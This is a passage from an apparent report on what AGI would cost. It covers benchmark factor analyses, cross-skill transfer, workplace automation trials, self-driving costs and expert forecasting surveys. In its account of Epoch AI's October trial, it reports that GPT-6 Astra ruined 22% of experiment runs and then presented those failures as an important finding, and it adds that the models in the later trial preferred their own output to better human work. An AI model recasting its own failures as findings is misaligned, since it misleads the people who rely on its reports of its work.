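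Some studies find a single factor, but Burnell and colleagues found three in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the basic ability to predict text. The *ADELE technical blog* takes this conflict as a sign that the studies did not meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is that the tests cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. Tests that leave out music and manual work cannot show whether those skills improve along with algebra.

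Epoch AI relies on the common factor for its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. In its basic form, the technique assumes that

*expected score = σ(α × (C − D))*

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

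One number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for individual fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 167 for software. These gaps are small on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

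### A factor without a general ability

Language models could improve in many subjects at once without progress in one subject causing progress in another, since newer models have usually had more computation, more data and better training in every subject. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

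One factor can explain most of the variation in models' test scores even if practising one skill never helps with another. Suppose five tests measure skills that have nothing in common, but 90% of the variation in each score comes from how much computation developers used and the other 10% from chance. Every pair of tests would then correlate at 0.9, and one factor would explain 92% of the variation.

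Krakauer tried to remove part of this effect. For each test, he fitted a line to the scores by release date and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation was still 0.71, and one factor still explained 77%. So the factor doesn't just reflect later models being better. But adjusting for release date doesn't adjust for size, which can differ enormously between models released in the same month.

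*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) took account of model size directly, using results from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which appeared to stand in for the number of parameters. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit to the data improved.

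This may seem to count against general intelligence, but it matters less for cost. If making one model larger improves its law, chemistry and programming together, a developer pays for the improvement once, whether or not anyone calls the result general intelligence. Costs would add up across subjects only if developers also did separate work on each one.

Epoch AI describes these possibilities as two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

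Epoch AI found one hint of the contingent world in its data. After the general factor, the next largest pattern separated models that were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of the models with this profile were versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence. That evidence is also inconclusive, because data bought for one industry may help models in others.

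The general factor may also be getting weaker. When Krakauer analysed models from different periods separately, using four of the tests, the factor explained 92% of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months and 64% after that. He thinks models are developing along more dimensions and becoming what Minsky called a society of minds. But the last figure comes from only four models. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests, so the remaining differences between them were mostly chance, which lowers correlations.

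All these studies compare models with one another, not with people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions almost impossible, while for many models the opposite has been true. A model could therefore be far ahead of other models on the general factor and still be unable to do something every office worker can do.

### Training one skill and testing another

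Training a model on one subject and testing it on others is a more direct way to separate the deep world from the contingent one.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields. They first tested more than 20 open-weight models trained to reason, and found that for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost general abilities, while those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, carried their gains over well to other fields. How much learning one skill helps a model with others therefore depends partly on the training method.

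How much practice in one field helps in another also depends on what the model already knows. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues collected 92,000 problems in six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science after practising in other fields. They needed practice in the same field to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or working with tables. The researchers attribute this difference to the models having seen far more mathematics, code and science in their original training text. If that is right, practice in other fields may help least with jobs that people seldom write about, and developers would have to pay for training in those jobs separately.

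*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) studied the earlier stage of training by comparing models trained on text that included computer code with models trained on ordinary text alone. Adding code improved scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and for general knowledge by up to 4.2%, while programming scores improved twelvefold. Learning to program helped a little with other skills, but not nearly enough to replace learning them.

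These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and none measured how much less training a second skill needs after the first, which a cost estimate requires. A test suited to the leading models would use a task that is certainly new to them. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark and checking whether its scores follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

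Games released after a model's training come fairly close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results for Slay the Spire, a card game that requires long chains of decisions. Within six months, leading models went from struggling to finish it to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Players have written a great deal about the game, which is almost ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games in the sequel and 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, and top human players win about 95% of games on it. Even so, the model could apply much of what it knew to a game it had read far less about. OpenAI Five, which had learned only one game, could not have done anything like this.

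### How broad the best models are

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions written by specialists in many academic subjects. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. The tools account for some of the difference, but the improvement is still very large. A single model can now answer most of an exam that no human specialist could pass outside their own field.

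General models also do well on very different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where models operate ordinary computer programs, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. An older approach to AI would have used a separate program for each of these tests.

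Mathematical results from 2026 show how deep these abilities can go. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of values. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input. Claude models are general systems that people also use to write letters and check contracts, unlike Deep Blue, which was built to play chess.

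OpenAI's results are harder to interpret as evidence about generality. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra, another general model, with helping to solve long-standing open problems, but the model may not have produced every proof. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts called her field's two big open problems. If a system specialised in mathematics produced these solutions, they are evidence of what AI can do in mathematics but not much evidence of what that system could do in other fields. Even a proof by a general model shows depth more than breadth. Mathematics is also unusually suited to practice by trial and error, because a computer can check a formal proof automatically.

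### Where the same models fail

The best evidence that test scores overstate generality comes from Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

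Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been unusable. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced none. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart. Models generally did better at well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgment.

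Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so the index misses a good deal of what this work requires. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

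The models were useful for some tasks despite their failing average. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had also removed a simple charting task from the October study because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The study covers one small research organization with demanding standards, so the results could differ for more routine office work.

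Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of the same name that covers a wider sample of work, with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects, and the work was worth over $140,000. Human judges compare each AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version.

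When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best system produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, a sixfold increase in less than a year. Its work on five out of six projects still fell short. For example, its 3D model of an engagement ring was much better than those of earlier systems, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional.

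Failures did not become more common as projects got longer. Models could finish some programming and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. This pattern fits a mixture of shared abilities and particular gaps, such as in hearing or in controlling software that responds in real time. It is harder to explain if models have one general ability and tasks vary only in difficulty. One such gap can affect many jobs, so closing it might make many of them possible at once.

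A model that can sometimes do a job may not be cheaper than a person. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 for each project. If it used the whole budget every time and succeeded 15.8% of the time, each acceptable piece of work would cost about $950. The average project was worth a little over $580 to a professional. The client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable work.

### Driving and other physical skills

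Self-driving cars show how much it can cost to automate a single skill. Google began its project in 2009, but the project's successor, Waymo, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise, then stopped funding robotaxi development in December 2024. In 2022, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the whole industry had spent around $100 billion.

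The money eventually produced useful vehicles. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week and that, by the company's analysis, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Seventeen years after the project began, the cars still had trouble with a situation most adults can handle after a few dozen hours of lessons.

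This is the best evidence for the view that every task needs its own expensive project. At $100 billion per task, automating the 18,797 job tasks on the US government's list would cost about $1.9 quadrillion. At $10 billion per task, roughly what General Motors spent without success, it would cost $188 trillion.

Driving is probably much more expensive to automate than most tasks, though. A mistake can kill someone, so developers have to eliminate even errors that happen once in millions of miles. In an office, a person can usually correct a bad draft before it does harm. The $100 billion also paid for many competing companies to solve the same problems, and for cars and sensors as well as software. Most of it went to methods that predate today's language models.

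More recent results in robotics suggest that general models can make physical skills cheaper to add. Playground, a company that tests robot software, combines results from several robot benchmarks into an index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two language models now rank first and second on the index, ahead of every system designed to control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 drove much of the recent progress. On Playground's measure, which is based on the odds of one system beating another, the best system improved more than ninefold in three months, after improving 2.4-fold in the previous year.

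On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since the beginning of 2025, the best system now completes 43% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier. It is still unreliable on most of the tasks, and the robots are slow. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained their models on robot control, which would mean that less of the improvement came from other skills. Even if so, they added that training to models that were already useful for office work, instead of building a new system for each machine.

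### The cost of one more task

These results suggest that the cost of each additional task, which the formula adds to a fixed cost, varies enormously. For many written tasks it seems to be close to zero, because people regularly give general models jobs that no developer specifically prepared them for. It is higher for work that requires good judgment, because it is hard to write a program to score that work. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%. A developer who trained a model with that judge would often reward work that clients reject, and so would have to keep paying people to check the work. Physical tasks where mistakes are dangerous have so far been the most expensive to add.

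This variety makes a total of a quadrillion dollars hard to reach. Suppose 1% of the 18,797 tasks each cost $100 billion, as driving did, and the rest cost $1 billion each, which is probably far too much for most of them. The total would be about $37 trillion. To reach a quadrillion dollars, about 9,900 tasks, more than half, would have to cost as much as driving.

A developer could also postpone the most expensive tasks or skip them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) limits its benchmark to 11 valuable fields, such as chip design, law and biology, because many other tasks are not worth the price of the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being weak at software engineering. AGI would need to cover more than those 11 fields, but would not need to repair roofs or drive.

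It is unclear how much it costs for a model to learn something that developers have not trained it for. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test of whether models get better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly. The first results suggested that they struggle to improve. If that remains true, developers will have to keep paying to prepare models for unfamiliar work. Current benchmarks cannot show how much of the remaining work is unfamiliar.

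## Estimates of how far AI research has come

Another way to judge how much work remains is to ask researchers how far their fields have come. A field that took twenty years to cover a tenth of the distance to human level should need two hundred years in total at the same pace. This method, called a fractional-progress estimate, has produced some of the longest forecasts for AGI.

### Hanson's survey

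Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he went to a conference on probability in AI and compared the field with what he remembered. The demonstration that most impressed him was of a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Evaluators judged that 27% of its sentences were true and that 8% described something important.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that research on probability had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at a conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he put the same question to experts he met at talks and workshops. He wanted them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas where progress happened to be good.

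AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers, including these:

| Subfield | Expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | Under 0.5% | Not given |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | Steady |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese | 5% | Slowing down |
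| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | Steady |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi | 10% | Slowing down |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie | 20% | Not given |
| Constraint satisfaction (such as timetabling) | Boi Faltings | Already past human level | Not given |

The forecast then takes one line of arithmetic:

*years still needed = (20 ÷ share covered) − 20*

An answer of 10% implies 180 more years, and an answer of 5% implies 380. Hanson first concluded that at least a century probably remained, and later estimated two to four centuries for a typical subfield. He expected a broadly capable AI to take even longer because it would need human-level ability in most subfields. This expectation depends on his view that intelligence consists of a great many separate skills.

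### From a slow pace to an enormous bill

Hanson's estimate of time can be turned into a cost by assuming a rate of spending. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on AI, which is about what nine large cloud companies are investing in 2026, the total over 380 years would be $380 trillion. If spending also grew by 2% a year, the total would pass $1 quadrillion after about 154 years and reach $93 quadrillion after 380. Someone who accepted Hanson's pace could therefore reach Mahoney's figure without measuring how much people know.

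This calculation assumes that progress per year stays constant regardless of spending, so a trillion dollars in 2026 would produce no more progress than a far smaller annual budget did in the 1990s. One could just as easily assume constant progress per dollar. If the field had spent a hypothetical $20 billion in Hanson's twenty years and covered 5% of the distance, the other 95% would cost $380 billion, which is less than five months of spending at $1 trillion a year.

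The same 5% can therefore lead to a cost estimate of $380 billion or $93 quadrillion. Neither assumption is realistic. More spending has clearly sped up progress, but each improvement has tended to need much more computation than the last.

Measuring progress against computing power is more natural, but Hanson's pace then leads to an absurd result. Computing became roughly a thousand times cheaper in the twenty years his experts were looking back on. If every 5% of progress takes another thousandfold increase in computation, the remaining nineteen steps multiply it by 10⁵⁷. Even a project that began with a single operation would end up using 10¹⁶ times the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimated for all of evolution. Evolution produced people with far less, so progress towards human level cannot need a thousandfold increase for every 5%.

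A defender of the estimate could reply that researchers lacked ideas, not computing power. Hanson could not easily give that reply, because he thinks most of AI's successes came when cheaper hardware let researchers run old methods with more computing power.

More likely, the experts were roughly right about the past and the straight-line extrapolation was wrong. Suppose someone invests $1,000 at 10% a year and wants $1 million. After twenty years she has about $6,700, having made only 0.6% of the gain she needs. At that average pace she would need 3,500 years in total, but because her returns compound, she will get there in 73. If AI improves in a similar way, because the resources going into it keep multiplying, the field can seem to have barely started for most of its history.

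### Why one survey gave 372 years and another gave 36

In 2016 AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers, asking what fraction of the distance their area had covered since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated from both sets of answers, counting from 2020. ("HLAI" is human-level AI.)

| Who answered | Number of people | Median years from 2020 |
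|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

The figure of 372 years follows from an answer of 5% in 2012. If 20 years of research produced 5% of the progress needed, all of it would take 400 years. Of those, 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020, which leaves 372.

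Experience seems to explain much of the difference, since Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. However, the 142-year figure comes from just eight people, so it is very rough.

Veterans may give longer estimates because most of the progress was recent. If a field covers 1% of the distance in one decade and 4% in the next, someone who worked through both would report 5% in twenty years, which implies 400 years in total. A newcomer who saw only the second decade would report 4% in ten years, which implies 250. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that newcomers overestimate the significance of progress.

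In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. Only nine of Hanson's experts gave an answer, and four of them (44%) said the same. If the acceleration continued, all the dates in the table are too late.

Before the larger survey existed, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, had noticed that two sets of expert estimates seemed to conflict. In the early 2010s, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts directly when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. The median answer was an even chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The estimates from Hanson's experts seemed to imply that it was centuries away.

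In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) listed nine possible explanations. Hanson's sample was small and might have included unusually slow subfields, and people may have tended to agree with him because he asked in conversation. People are also known to be too optimistic when asked directly when a project will finish, and extrapolating from the past can correct this bias. If that bias is the explanation, Hanson's method would be the more reliable one. Researchers might also have had good reasons to expect acceleration, or have been thinking of steady exponential growth without calling it acceleration. They might have expected a few fast-moving subfields to produce human-level AI without the rest. One or both of the questions might also be too hard for the answers to mean anything.

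The 2016 survey was a partial test, because researchers from the same group answered both kinds of question. Their median answer to the direct question was 36 years from 2020, the same as the extrapolation. If direct questions made people optimistic, the extrapolation should have given a much later date. The gap Grace noticed therefore probably had more to do with whom Hanson asked than with how he asked.

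Her suggestion about fast-moving subfields also looks good in hindsight. Natural language processing had come further than most fields on Hanson's list, and the language models it produced are now used for tasks that belonged to several of the others. On Playground's index, they have even overtaken specialized systems at controlling robots. Hanson's rule of judging fields by their old definitions was a sensible guard against hindsight, but it could not account for one field's methods taking over another's.

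### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

AI Impacts repeated its survey on a much larger scale in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued without major disruption.

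Others were asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The 69-year gap is very odd, because a surgeon's job consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do the surgeon's job. The survey assigned questions at random, so one group is unlikely to have been more pessimistic by chance. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

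Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the later date was not supposed to include the time employers need to adopt machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless interprets that date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point out two differences. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. And before the question about all occupations, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks".

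Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Researchers asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates, such as twenty years ahead, put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that combining a few answers from each person into one curve requires several judgement calls. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace defends the survey as a fair sample of what researchers think, with a response rate of 15% from around 20,000 invitations. But she says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

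Both questions describe something close to full automation, since they cover all work and require machines to be cheaper than people. Spending a quadrillion dollars between 2023 and 2047 would take about $42 trillion a year, a third of the world's present output. Spending it by 2116, the later date, would still take about $11 trillion a year. The survey did not ask about cost, but it is hard to believe that researchers who chose 2047 were imagining an effort on that scale.

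The researchers also answered the fractional-progress question again. A straight-line projection from their answers gave a median of 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years when they were asked directly. A large group of researchers had again given answers very different from those of Hanson's experts.

A newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, uses a definition of AGI closer to this report's. It regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026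 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. Including it would move the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s, which is later than the 2023 survey's date for machines that do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The experts thus gave a later date for an easier target, which is a good reason not to take any of these years too literally.

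Other forecasts are earlier. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

Individual opinions can change even faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI programmer, dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

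### How past forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions against what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Of the groups he looked at, only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and by a small margin.

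Todd, who had published an article arguing that AGI might arrive by 2030, also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he joined the expert panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were more optimistic than those of most of the panel. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

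Researchers' forecasts about open problems were even further off. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although mathematicians could take several years to validate the result. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

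He blames part of his error on treating progress on tests as linear. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who sees the first step and then adds two points a year will soon predict scores that are too low. Hanson's extrapolation, which spans centuries, has the same weakness.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a group that didn't do badly, the 421 people who took a survey around the beginning of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

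| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

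They predicted most of the test scores closely but badly underestimated revenue, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well on these questions as those who expected them sooner. Accurately predicting next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about when AGI will arrive.

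Researchers have also been too optimistic about some things. AI Impacts asked about 18 milestones in both its 2016 survey and its later ones, and the expected dates for 15 of them moved later. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right not to expect large effects on employment and economic growth by now. The record is a reason to move forecasts of ability earlier, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon machines will do everyone's job.

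Researchers can now measure some of this progress directly instead of asking experts to estimate it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's job descriptions and had experienced workers judge how well AI did them. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at more than 70%. Improvement was broad and gradual, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks.

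If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. They chose tasks that a language model could attempt and counted work as a success if it was just good enough, so these rates don't measure the distance to AGI. Even so, the forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field needs centuries to get anywhere near human level.

### Early guesses that AGI would be cheap

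Before large language models, some people did not expect AGI to be expensive. In one online debate from that time, a participant who favoured imitating the brain's cortex guessed that AGI would cost $1–100 billion and take 5–20 years. The participant modelled this guess on the Apollo programme, which they said cost about $170 billion in 2005 dollars over 14 years.

Another participant objected that most people working on AGI had no idea how hard it was. The first replied that researchers who understood the difficulty tended to move to easier problems, so many of those who stayed didn't understand it. If that is true, there is reason to be cautious about AGI enthusiasts' cost estimates, whether low or high.

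The bottom of the range was certainly too low. Anthropic alone now spends $1 billion on computing about every nine days, and nobody has built AGI yet. The top looks low too, since companies bought about $355 billion of AI chips from 2023 through 2025, although they used many of them to serve customers.

The old guess of $100 billion for AGI is one ten-thousandth of a quadrillion dollars, so it could be far too low and still be closer than the quadrillion-dollar estimate. If AGI ended up costing $10 trillion, about five times everything Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have ever spent on capital investment, both figures would be off by a factor of 100. Below $10 trillion, the old guess would be closer, though it was never meant to cover the full automation that Mahoney had in mind.

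## Whether building AGI takes the labour of a civilisation

A company that could afford the computation and training data might still have too few people to build AGI. Every AI laboratory depends on mathematics, chips, power grids and software that millions of other people developed over centuries. One could conclude that only a whole civilisation can build AGI, and that the cost should include the labour of billions of people.

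### Inventions as the work of societies

François Chollet made a version of this argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was arguing against the idea that an AI slightly more capable than people could redesign itself and soon leave them far behind. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes much of the essay and answers it point by point. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

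Chollet thought that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". Billions of brains have accumulated knowledge over thousands of years, and "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". He expected this to take centuries, and expected that no single AI would be able to do the same.

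Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, has spent much of his career on the evidence for this view of intelligence. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that innovations emerge from people learning from one another, and that societies act as collective brains. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) points out that several people independently invented calculus, the radio and the telephone, which suggests the necessary ideas were already in circulation. It says the pace of innovation depends on how many people there are, how well connected they are and how differently they think. It also describes a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, which found that counties with more people produced more innovations per person, and that people with the same surname patented more if they lived in a more diverse county.

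*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) extends the argument to AI. Language models learn from what societies have written, and Evans and his colleagues found that some reasoning models work through hard problems by simulating a debate between several points of view. They expect the next great advance to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and they compare its growth to that of a city, much as Hanson compared a mind to New York.

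### From a society to billions of workers

The argument that AGI would cost a quadrillion dollars has three steps. The first is that inventions come from societies. The second is that AGI would be harder than any earlier invention, so it needs the largest society there is. The third is that somebody must therefore pay for the labour of billions of people. The evidence for the first step is good, but the other two don't follow from it.

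Adding people speeds up innovation less and less as a society grows. In the mathematical model in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, the rate of innovation rises with population but approaches a ceiling, because people must spend time learning what others have discovered. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the complexity of a culture tends to grow with the logarithm of its population. If complexity were proportional to that logarithm, going from 100,000 people to 8 billion would only double it. Music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and large groups are sometimes less innovative than small ones.

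Close connections can also do harm. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and the whole country settled on petrol cars for a century.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. MIRI takes this as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently, because speech carries so little information. In a more extreme case, the program AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. These cases refute the general claim that nobody can outdo the combined efforts of a large population, but they don't show that a small team could build AGI, because board games have exact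 rules.

The idea of a collective brain even gives a reason to think that most people are unnecessary for any particular invention. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that a society doesn't need any specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't need any specific neuron. Europe would have had calculus without Newton, because Leibniz also invented it, and nearly everyone else alive at the time played no part in inventing it.

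### Labour already paid for

In his 1958 essay "I, Pencil", Leonard Read observed that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Making one takes loggers, graphite miners and the people who make their saws, ships and coffee. A pencil still costs only a few cents because these people also make other things, and each buyer pays for a tiny part of their work.

The same reasoning applies to AGI. The world has produced goods and services worth roughly $3 quadrillion over the past fifty years, at today's prices. If the cost of AGI included all the work behind modern science and industry, it would soon pass Mahoney's figure, but the cost of a pencil would have to include that work too. Inventing the transistor and writing Wikipedia are sunk costs, meaning that people have already paid them and can't recover them. AI developers use the results without paying those costs again.

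The price of AGI depends on the additional labour, meaning work that people still have to do because somebody is building it. Some of this is upkeep, such as the daily staffing of chip factories. The price of a chip already includes the wages of the factory's staff and of the miners and lorry drivers who supply it, so adding the supply chain's labour to what developers spend on chips would count it twice.

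### How many people are building AI

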